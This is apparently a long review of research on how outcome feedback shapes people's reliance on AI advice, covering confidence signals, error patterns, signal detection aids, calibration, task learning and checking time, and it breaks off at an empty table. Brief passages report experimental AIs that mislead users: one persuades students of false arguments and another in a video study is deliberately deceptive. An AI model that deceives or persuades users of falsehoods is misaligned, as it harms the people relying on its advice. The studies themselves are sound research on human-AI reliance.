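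People found the reversed signal much harder to learn. In that group, 44% never learned it (their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower), compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. By the end, these participants gave the AI's confidence almost no weight. They had learned that high confidence did not mean the answer was right, but they had not learned that it meant the answer was wrong.

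The experiment had no group without feedback, but the feedback almost certainly caused the improvement, because participants had no other way to learn what the confidence scores meant. However, the scores were an unusually clear signal, and an ideal observer could have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Participants also never formed their own answers, and doing so could have helped or distracted them.

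### Simple and complex error patterns

People can also use features of a case to judge whether to accept the advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which workers checked objects on a production line for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept it or press a button that gave them the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so accepting paid only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could not learn to spot defects and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

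Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that workers had to discover from the results. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Bansal and colleagues describe how one worker learned this rule. After an early loss, the worker started rejecting advice about small red circles, but kept accepting it for small blue ones and losing money. The worker then learned to reject advice about those too, and after one more mistake on a small red circle, realised that colour did not matter. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

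Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. The number of possible rules helps explain this. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules of the "small circle" type, and five allow 40. Each result rules out some of these rules, but workers have to remember which ones.

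The researchers also made the pattern less reliable. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but still right on all the others. Workers still improved with practice, though more slowly as the pattern became less reliable. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of those that did not, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%. This resembles the older cue experiments, in which people struggled to keep to a good rule after it failed by chance.

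The payments may also have contributed to that last result. When Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was always right. Workers therefore had less to gain from learning the rule, and sometimes lost 16 cents even when they applied it correctly. Repeating the experiment with smaller penalties would show whether they had failed to learn the rule or had decided that accepting was not worth the risk.

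Each version had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. This probably also excluded some who tried and failed to learn, so the results may make the patterns look easier to learn than they are. Still, the differences between versions suggest that one AI can be more useful than another that is equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider giving up a little accuracy to make errors easier for users to predict. They also warn that an update can make what users have learned about an AI out of date. In earlier work, they found that a more accurate model could lower the team's performance if it made new errors where users had learned to trust the AI.

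### The user's own certainty

People with some skill at a task can also notice when the AI contradicts something they feel sure about. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found that people can use this sign very well. They asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. For 192 of the images, the AI shaded the likely categories in green, with darker shades for greater confidence. After every image, participants saw the correct answer, with the AI's prediction still on the screen.

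Each group worked with an AI that was less accurate than people working alone, about as accurate, or more accurate. All three versions improved participants' accuracy. With the weakest AI, participants did better than either they or the AI did alone, so they must have followed much of its good advice and rejected many of its errors. Even when participants reported low confidence, they were far more accurate than if they had always copied the AI.

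Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also compared participants with an upper bound in which an image counted as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right. Participants came close to this bound with all three AIs. They could in principle exceed it, because the shading sometimes showed several possible categories, and a participant could recognise the right one even if it was neither their own first guess nor the AI's.

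The researchers suggest three reasons for this success. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, rating their confidence made them think about each decision, and feedback taught them about the AI. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate these reasons. Feedback may often have mattered little, since someone who can see a bear can reject the label "oven" without knowing the earlier results.

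Without feedback, some people may treat AI advice that seems wrong to them as if they had seen it proven wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where an AI contradicted someone who was at least 90% sure of an answer and who then hardly changed their mind. On the next task, these participants changed their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. This may reflect lost trust, but such cases also came mostly from people who rarely changed their estimates anyway, and analyses with controls gave mixed results. If people do react this way, they will trust the AI less for contradicting them even when they are the ones who are wrong, and only seeing the outcome could correct them.

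### Why people underuse reliable aids

In signal detection experiments, where people decide whether a faint target is present, people using automated aids often perform worse than they would if they ideally combined the aid's advice with their own evidence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people an aid that was right 93% of the time and compared their performance with seven statistical models of how two decision makers might combine their judgments.

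The ideal user weighs the aid's advice against their own evidence, and requires stronger evidence to contradict a more reliable aid. If an aid is right 96% of the time and says a target is present, the odds are 24 to 1 in favour, so the user should disagree only if their own evidence against a target is stronger than that. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and fairly weak evidence is enough.

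*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a "sluggish" strategy that earlier researchers had proposed to explain people's poor performance. People using it adjust the evidence they require in the right direction, but not far enough. The table shows how much making only half of the ideal adjustment would hurt the performance of a sluggish user who is right 77% of the time alone and whose errors are independent of the aid's.

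| Aid's accuracy | Ideal user | Sluggish user |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| 85% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| 96% | 96.1% | 94.1% |

The sluggish user loses almost nothing with the weak aid, because little adjustment was needed. With the best aid, they lose two percentage points and do worse than if they had always followed it, because they reject too much correct advice based on weak impressions.

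Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found a similar pattern with aids of these three accuracies. Only the two more accurate aids improved people's ability to detect targets, but people came closest to ideal performance with the least accurate one. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) repeated the finding with 127 participants, who fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not rely on the aid more when it was more reliable or when the task was harder.

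A certainty rating from the aid does not necessarily solve the problem of knowing which advice to accept. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reported that people performed poorly even with a sensitive aid that gave its certainty on every trial. They also used the aid less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgments.

These experiments varied the aid or the task, so they can't show how much feedback would help. Berger and colleagues list *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) among the studies that gave outcome feedback, but people in that experiment still used the aid less well than they could have.

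The image study may have turned out better because people could often tell whether they had recognised an object. A faint target leaves a much less definite impression. Someone who is unsure whether they saw anything can't rely much on that impression to tell when the aid is wrong, and may not realise how unreliable it is.

### Experiments that randomise feedback

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that randomly gave or withheld feedback and reported agreement with right and wrong advice separately. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), one of two recent experiments that come close, randomly assigned 270 people to receive feedback or not while they predicted incomes. For the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, the researchers recorded how often they gave up a right answer for wrong advice and how often they kept a wrong answer despite right advice. The researchers analysed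 how these errors related to people's self-confidence, but did not compare the errors between people who received feedback and people who did not.

Jones and colleagues also compared people with and without feedback, but students could not predict from the AI's earlier errors when it would be wrong next. Even before any feedback, students could tell some true arguments from false ones. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, the AI persuaded 84% of students when its argument was true and 53% when it was false.

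Better-designed advice does not reliably help people judge which advice to accept. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, more detailed advice made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. About 32% of the advice they rejected was wrong, which is only slightly above the 25% expected from rejecting advice at random, since the AI was wrong on 25% of trials.

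### The re-analysis of 74 studies

Without such experiments, researchers can compare studies that gave feedback with studies that did not. Berger and colleagues did this with the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). The original analysis measured synergy, which is how much better people and an AI did together than the better of the two alone. Synergy was negative on average. It was positive when people were better than the AI at the task and negative when the AI was better. Showing the AI's confidence or explanations did not produce synergy overall.

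The typical study had one session, with no practice trials or outcome feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. Ten of the 74 studies had conditions with feedback, which almost always came after every case. Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback, in standard deviations. Each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the statistical model.

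| | Number of effects | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies, feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations, feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all studies, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69). The data were about 2.4 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it did not, which is weak evidence for an effect. Among studies with explanations, the difference was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), and the data were 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference. Studies without explanations showed no sign of a difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check when the AI is reliable.

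The evidence for this is weaker than the ratio of 21 suggests. Berger and colleagues list only four of the ten feedback studies as using explanations, so all 24 effects come from those four. Their tasks were predicting whether offenders would reoffend, judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions, labelling images, and classifying pictures of leaves and livers. Anything else these studies had in common could have produced the difference. Even the estimate of 0.30 has an interval that includes zero and negative values.

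No study in the set randomly varied feedback, so the researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that were easier to learn, or AIs whose skills complemented people's. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adding one study characteristic from the original meta-analysis each time, and the direction of the effects did not change. Any one of those characteristics is therefore less likely to explain the result, but several together, or one that nobody recorded, still could.

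Synergy also doesn't measure discrimination directly. It can rise from negative to zero just because people follow a superior AI more often. It can also rise because feedback has taught people the task itself, if the people working alone didn't get the same feedback.

However, the average may hide some learning, because most of the studies reported performance over all trials, including those before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found, in three datasets that recorded individual trials, that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. This agrees with the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Li and Steyvers, where feedback helped because there was a clear pattern to find.

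### Why explanations may need feedback

Ahn and colleagues randomised both feedback and explanations, and found that feedback worked about equally well with or without explanations. Their experiment is stronger evidence about cause and effect than the re-analysis, which it seems to contradict, but it gave people little opportunity to learn from explanations.

The chart covering all couples never changed, so it could not show when the AI was wrong. The charts for individual couples could in principle have shown this, but an AI of that accuracy makes only about two errors in ten cases, which is far too few to learn which kinds of chart go with mistakes.

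The explanation also has to be accurate enough to learn from. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to predict an AI's decisions and received feedback after each training case. The explanations were correct 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the time, depending on the group. Average accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh trial in the 100% group, but never in the other three. Predicting an AI's decision is a different task from judging whether it is right, but the difficulty is similar. People may fail to learn from an explanation that is usually informative if it sometimes misleads them.

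Both results could therefore be correct. Feedback might make explanations useful over many cases if the explanations look different when the AI is wrong, but not over ten cases with general charts. Alternatively, Ahn and colleagues may be right in general, and the four studies in the re-analysis may have been unusual. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly varying feedback and explanations over a hundred or more cases, using explanations known to differ between right and wrong predictions.

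### Could an ideal user have done better?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that in many experiments, researchers blame participants for errors they could not have avoided. In their view, researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have found a better one. They examined 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, the tasks had correct answers and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those ten did so only in some conditions.

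Hullman and colleagues use the example of people who decide whether to book a flight with help from an AI that predicts delays. Suppose the AI predicts a delay, and participants know only that it is right 80% of the time, on delayed and punctual flights alike. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance of a delay is 80%. If one flight in ten is delayed, it is only 31%. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell which figure applies. If they follow the AI and the flight leaves on time, researchers might record overreliance, even though the participant couldn't have worked out that the AI was wrong.

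Outcome feedback can supply the missing information by showing participants how often flights are delayed and how often the AI is right. But Hullman and colleagues point out that people can learn very little from any single case, so experiments that rely on feedback alone need many cases. They also warn that feedback can contradict what participants were told, for instance if researchers state an accuracy of 80% and then show cases on which the AI does worse.

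Berger and colleagues cite this argument, that most participants never had a fair chance to learn, to explain why research on synergy has had such discouraging results. The argument is a good reason to distrust general claims that people can't tell right advice from wrong, but it doesn't show that they would succeed with better information. The baggage screeners received feedback and still underused their aid, and nearly half of the people in Li and Steyvers's reversed group failed to learn a signal that was almost perfectly informative.

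The argument also does not invalidate comparisons between randomly assigned groups, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. If a group given feedback rejects more wrong advice than a group without it, but no more right advice, feedback has improved its ability to tell the two apart, even if neither group could have made perfect decisions.

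## What users learn about their own judgment

Revealing the correct answer shows users whether they were right, as well as whether the AI was. When the two disagree, the user should follow whichever is more likely to be right, which requires knowing how good their own judgment is. Suppose a user is right on 65% of two-option cases but believes they are right on 80%, and correctly believes that the AI is right on 75%. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the AI is right in 62% of disagreements, but the user will think it is right in only 43% and keep their own answers.

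Feedback could show this user that their accuracy is only 65%, in which case they should follow the AI more. It could also teach them the task. If their accuracy rose to 85%, the AI would be right in only 35% of disagreements, and they should follow it less. Their estimate of the AI's accuracy stays at 75% in both cases, so a researcher who only counted how often they followed the AI could mistake either effect for a change in trust.

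### Knowing that the aid makes fewer errors

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) argue that people's use of an automated aid depends on the difference between its reliability and their own. They describe experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill for three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides showed a soldier, sometimes well camouflaged. Students decided whether a soldier was there, rated their confidence, and only then saw the answer of an automated "contrast detector".

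At the end of the experiment, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the detector had made. Students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes, Knox and colleagues (1999), 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

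These students had little money at stake. If a student had been wrong on 20% of the slides and the detector on 10%, choosing the detector would have raised the expected payment from $4.00 to $4.50. The 81% also covers only students who knew the error counts, so it doesn't show whether the counts changed anyone's mind. Still, it suggests that a clear comparison is often not enough to get people to choose the detector. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they made their choice because they trusted the detector less than themselves.

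Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three mistakes that could lead to such choices. People may not realise that they can choose between the aid and their own judgment, they may misjudge how well each would do, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. Error counts can correct a misjudgment, but seeing more counts would not change the mind of a student who already believed them and still preferred their own answers.

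When students saw the detector's answer before deciding, they were more likely to make an error when the detector was wrong (0.27) than when it was right (0.13), whatever its reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on advice that comes first and too little on advice that comes after they have decided. The two groups are not quite comparable, because one decided about each slide and the other made a single choice for ten trials. The students and the detector may also have made errors on the same difficult slides, which would produce a similar gap in error rates even among students who ignored the detector.

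Few experiments have varied whose results people see. Thiele and colleagues varied this in their hiring study and found no meaningful difference in people's use of the formula. People may pay more attention to one set of results than the other, much as the Rock-Paper-Scissors players considered the option they had not chosen only after a loss.

### Confidence that drifts toward the AI's

People's confidence in their own answers can also depend on how confident the AI is. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people each predicted whether 120 individuals earned more than $50,000 and rated their confidence in each prediction from 51 to 100%. They worked alone on the first 40 cases and the last 40. On the middle 40, they recorded their own answer and then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, which averaged 80.4%. The AI was right on 80% of these cases, while people working alone were right on about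 64%. After each case, half of the participants learned whether they had been right and, on the middle 40, whether the AI had been right.

People's average confidence moved toward the AI's during the middle stage. Without feedback, the gap between the two shrank by 0.53 standard deviations, and when people worked alone again, it was still 0.41 smaller than at the start. With feedback, the gap shrank by only 0.32, and the 0.18 reduction that remained afterward was not statistically significant. Although people's confidence became more like the AI's, their own accuracy did not change significantly between the stages.

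The researchers suggest that people imitate the AI's confidence, and that feedback counteracts this by reminding them of their own record. But everyone worked with the AI in the middle stage, so practice alone might have made people more confident. The researchers point out that some very confident people became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. However, people who give unusually high ratings at first will often give more moderate ones later by chance. The difference between the groups with and without feedback is better evidence, though it was small.

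For most participants, drifting toward the AI's confidence made their own confidence less accurate. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. If someone who is right 64% of the time moves from 74% confidence to 80%, their overconfidence grows from 10 points to 16. Among the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI's advice was right (a correlation of 0.34). They were also less likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice (−0.23), but their final accuracy was lower (−0.22). An AI that sounds confident might therefore make some users less willing to follow it, by making them more confident in themselves. These are correlations between people, so they don't show that correcting someone's confidence would improve their decisions.

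An AI that performs badly can lower people's confidence in themselves. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how people's confidence changes as they work with an AI in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. According to the summary in *As Confidence Aligns*, people's self-confidence rose after good results and fell after bad ones. When the AI became less accurate, people's decisions with it failed more often, and people lost confidence in themselves. They were also more likely to accept the AI's predictions when their self-confidence was low.

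If both findings hold for the same people, bad advice could make them more willing to accept further bad advice. The risk is greatest when feedback covers only the final decision, because users who gave up a correct answer may blame their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people who used the AI as an adviser and received feedback saw separately whether their first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were correct.

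### Learning the task from answers and explanations

Users who get better at the task need the AI less, regardless of their opinion of it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured how much people learned about nutrition from different kinds of help. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with one of three kinds of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

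With minimal feedback, participants gave an answer and then read "Correct" or "Not quite". With explained feedback, they also read the relevant fact. In the third condition, they saw a simulated AI's recommendation and the same fact before answering, and got no feedback afterward. The AI was always right, but the researchers told participants it was right only most of the time.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

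gain = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

The researchers ran three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, and changed the form of the AI's help each time. They calculated gain by dividing the rise in a person's score by the largest rise possible, so someone who went from 60% to 80% would have a gain of 0.5. If the score fell, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead. The table shows the average gain from the first question to the third.

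| Form of the AI's help | Minimal feedback | Explained feedback | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact before answering | 0.189 | 0.325 | 0.206 |
| Recommendation and fact after a first answer | 0.157 | 0.354 | 0.121 |
| Fact only, before answering | 0.138 | 0.320 | 0.342 |

In the first experiment, people improved more from the first question to the second when they could see the AI's advice (a gain of 0.341) than when they received either kind of feedback (less than 0.17). By the third question, though, people had learned no more from the AI than from minimal feedback, and significantly less than from explained feedback.

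Minimal feedback taught people little. It showed them which meal was correct but not why, so it may not have helped with the next pair. Gajos and Mamykina expected this, because earlier research with the same task had found that people learned no more from such feedback than from none. Even the gain of 0.189 may overstate the learning, because the formula weights improvements slightly more than declines. If two facts counted toward each score, someone who is right 70% of the time and learns nothing would have an average gain of about 0.08.

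The second experiment comes closest to comparing outcomes with advice. In both the explained-feedback and AI conditions, participants gave their own answer first and then saw the correct answer and the relevant fact. They learned much more when this information came as feedback (0.354) than as an AI's recommendation (0.121). One difference was that they knew the feedback was true, while the AI might have been wrong. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may have paid less attention to information from an AI, or treated it as optional because they could accept or reject the recommendation.

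When the AI gave people only the relevant fact and left them to work out the answer, they learned as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. A replication found the same result. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking learned more this way than those who did not (0.388 against 0.255). None of the experiments gave people both AI advice and the true answer, so they don't show whether outcome feedback would have helped people learn from the AI's recommendations.

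People may learn more from working with an AI over longer periods. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies of corporate credit ratings in which people's first estimates moved closer to the AI's over three sessions and their accuracy improved.

### Learning to spot AI-written text

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* that feedback improved both people's skill and how well they judged that skill, in a task without advice. The researchers showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts of about 100 words each. A person had written one text in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Participants tried to identify the human text in each of 17 pairs and rated their confidence. One group saw the correct answer after every pair, while the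 other learned their results only at the end.

People who received feedback became significantly better at picking the human text. The feedback gave them the answers without explanations or hints, so they had to work out for themselves what to look for.

Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident, and feedback largely corrected this. Many participants began with false ideas about how AI writes, for example that its style would be rigid, and such ideas produce confident errors. Seeing a few results can be enough to make people doubt them. This may be why people learned faster here than in many of the cue experiments, where they often had to find weak relationships without any strong expectation to correct. All the AI texts also came from one model, which probably made its habits easier to notice.

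If the participants also had an AI adviser, these gains in skill could change whether they should follow its advice. Suppose the adviser was right 60% of the time and its errors were unrelated to theirs. A person who is right 55% of the time should follow the adviser when they disagree, since it would be right in 55% of disagreements. If that person improved to 65%, the adviser would be right in only 45% of disagreements, and the person should then keep their own answer.

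### AI predictions in place of true answers

When the true answer is not available, an AI's prediction sometimes takes its place. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's calibration, or how well their stated probabilities match how often they are right. They asked 300 novices to judge the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants saw the true answer after each of the first 100 cells, an AI's prediction instead for the next 100, and neither for the last 180.

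The AI was about 94% accurate, and participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw probabilities that the researchers had adjusted to match its accuracy, which were below 10% or above 90% for most cells. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers described each person's errors with a line that relates their judgments to the true chances:

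log-odds of the true chance = α × log-odds of the judgment + β

Judgments are perfectly calibrated if α is 1 and β is 0, and too extreme if α is below 1. While participants were receiving true answers, α was about 0.28 in all three groups. When they gave a 90% probability that a cell was a blast, it was one only about two thirds of the time.

By the final phase, α had risen to 0.55 in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities, so a judgment of 90% corresponded to a true chance of about 77%. The other two groups remained almost as overconfident as before. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, with no sign of a difference between them. Hegeman and colleagues conclude that the cautious probabilities made people less certain in general but did not teach them which cells were hard to judge.

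This only partly fits the idea that people's confidence moves toward an AI's. The group that saw the more extreme probabilities did not become more certain, although it had room to. Almost half of people's initial judgments were in the extreme ranges, compared with over 80% of the AI's. People may be more willing to copy an AI's caution than its certainty, at least when they have just seen their own errors.

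Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier research in which outcome feedback did not improve calibration. They note that a perfect, well-calibrated AI would give only probabilities of 0 or 100%, which would amount to showing the true answers. In the text-detection study, feedback did improve the match between confidence and accuracy. The two findings may be compatible, because a person can learn to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong while remaining too confident overall. Someone who is 95% sure of their right answers and 85% sure of their wrong ones can partly tell them apart, but is still badly overconfident if half of the answers are wrong.

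AI probabilities may also influence people who see them together with the true answers. Hegeman and colleagues mention an earlier, similar experiment that showed both after every training trial, and the type of AI display mattered there too. In the 2026 experiment, no group kept receiving true answers in the second phase, so the experiment does not show whether another hundred outcomes would have improved people's calibration as much as the cautious AI did.

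## What feedback costs in time and effort

Outcome feedback takes time to study, and someone has to find out the true answer first. Feedback can also change how long users spend on later cases, because people tend to check an AI more after seeing it fail and less after seeing it succeed. Few experiments on AI advice have measured this time and effort, so most of the evidence comes from research on reaction times, programming and automation.

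### The parts of a trial

For each case, a user spends time reading it, weighing the advice, deciding and studying the result. The table lists ways feedback could plausibly change the time spent on each step.

| Part of the trial | Why feedback might lengthen it | Why feedback might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | The user looks for features that went with earlier errors | The user skims because the AI has done well |
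| Weighing the advice | The user checks more after seeing the AI fail | The user checks less after a run of right answers |
| Deciding | The user slows down after a mistake | The user knows whom to believe in a dispute |
| Studying the result | Without feedback, this part does not exist | – |

Viewing the result is the only part certain to add time, and how much it adds depends on the design. Castellan's students saw the correct arrow for exactly two seconds. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, participants saw the true cell type next to the image and their own judgment, and could study the screen for as long as they liked. A self-paced screen lets people move quickly past results they learn nothing from. Most of the feedback studies that Berger and colleagues analysed showed a result after every trial, so participants spent this time on every case.

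### Slowing after an error

People usually respond more slowly just after making a mistake. *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors* describes two explanations. People may become more careful, which should make their next response more accurate than usual, or the error may surprise and distract them, which should make that response less accurate.

Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, studied how people perform after an error when they cannot slow down. Participants pressed one of four keys depending on which symbol appeared. They always had to respond about two seconds after the trial began, but the symbol could appear at any time before that. In all four experiments, people were less accurate after an error, even when they had ample time, and they often repeated the same mistake. They needed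 no longer than usual to prepare a response, but were slightly less likely to carry it out correctly. That probability fell from 97% to 96% in the first experiment, and from 96% to 91% in one with no pause between trials. Adkins and colleagues suggest that people may slow down, when they can, to compensate for this lapse.

People may also slow down more after an error when errors are rare. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* found no slowing after visual error feedback, possibly because participants received it on at least half of the trials. If surprise matters, an error by a usually reliable AI should slow users more than an error by an unreliable one.

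For most AI-assisted decisions, this effect is probably too small to matter. Participants in the first experiment by Adkins and colleagues needed about half a second to prepare a response, so even a large relative slowdown would add little to a decision that takes a minute. The research also concerns people's own mistakes, and a user who learns that they correctly overruled the AI has not made one.

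### More checking after failures

Checking can take much longer than the pause after an error. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying an AI's suggestions. Feedback that changes how much people check could save or take up a lot of time.

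Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied checking in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent's code was correct once, contained a hidden error once, and visibly failed the automatic tests once. A failed test shows that the agent can be wrong, but it is not quite outcome feedback because it arrives before the programmer hands in the work.

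Programmers caught and fixed 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was significant (p = 0.046), but it comes from just 18 people. If the difference is real, people become more alert after a failure but relax after one success. However, programmers did not spend significantly longer on the hidden-error task when it came after the visible failure than when it came before it.

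Programmers spent longer on the tasks where they caught the hidden error, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 when they missed it. Part of the extra five minutes probably went into fixing the code, so the figures do not show how much checking it takes to find an error. Programmers usually did not realise that they had checked too little. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

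After the first round, the programmers learned how their three solutions had done. They had caught 10 of 36 hidden errors before this feedback, and they caught 18 of 35 after it. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but the programmers had also had more practice, and there was no comparison group without feedback. Their average confidence barely changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after).

### Less checking after successes

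In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one regular AI user said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Automation researchers call insufficient monitoring "complacency" if it leads to failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable. One study cited there found that people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

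People may also check an AI's answers less just because they are used to the tool. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds. By the third round, 10% fewer participants watched the relevant part of a short video without asking the AI, and 15% more asked the AI without watching. These figures include both people with a helpful AI and people with a deceptive one, so good results alone can't explain the change. Some people did notice a problem, since 15.7% of those with the deceptive AI checked its answer against a short video, compared with 7.9% of those with the helpful one.

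Checking less can be reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how long a worker should check an AI's output, in which a check is worth less when errors seem rarer. In the basic version, the best checking time falls in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the believed error rate. For example, if each minute of checking halves the chance of missing an existing error, each halving of the believed error rate shortens the best checking time by one minute.

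Combining the model with Bayesian counting shows how feedback could affect checking. A user who has counted 8 successes and 2 failures believes the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Ten more successes lower this to 10%, so the user should check for one minute less. One failure after that raises it to 14.3% (3 ÷ 21), which adds back about half a minute.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the shorter check lets through no more errors than the longer one did at 20%, because there are half as many to find. If the AI is still wrong 20% of the time and the user has just seen an unusually accurate run of answers, twice as many errors get through. Accurate feedback can therefore save time for a user who trusts the AI too little. It can also lead a user who trusts the AI too much to spend more time checking and let fewer errors through.

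### What experiments on AI advice have measured

Few studies seem to compare response times or rated effort with and without outcome feedback. The closest figures come from the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues. Students who received feedback exchanged an average of 6.1 messages with the AI per conversation, compared with 5.9 for students who received none. Conversations with feedback lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The two experiments took place at different times, and the averages combine conversations in which the AI was right with those in which it was wrong. Feedback could therefore have led students to question a bad AI for longer and a good one more briefly without changing the overall average much.

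Ahn and colleagues randomly gave or withheld feedback, but their closest measure of effort was how easy people found the AI to understand. The average rating was above 4 out of 5 in every group except one in the first experiment, which received both feedback and explanations for individual couples and averaged slightly below 4. The two together may have been harder to take in, but the second experiment showed no such dip. The rating is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a system can be easy to understand and still tiring to use.

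*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) recorded how long people took over each decision and how mentally demanding they said the decisions were, but its main outcome measures were people's actions and game scores.

Even good timing data can be hard to interpret. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that people who trust a system highly may be unprepared when it needs their attention and so respond more slowly, but that the evidence is mixed. Activity on the screen is also a poor guide to effort. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 62.2% of their time without typing when they caught a hidden error, compared with 42.5% when they missed it.

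### Speed and overreliance

Researchers need to measure both time and accuracy, because people can often trade one for the other. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give sick aliens. Each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. The best medicine scored 1 point, a second-best medicine half a point and a wrong one nothing. The table shows the results for people who saw the AI's advice alongside the puzzle and for people who gave a first answer before seeing it. Overreliance here includes following advice to give the second-best medicine.

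| | Advice with the puzzle, no timers | Advice with the puzzle, timers | Advice after a first answer, no timers | Advice after a first answer, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
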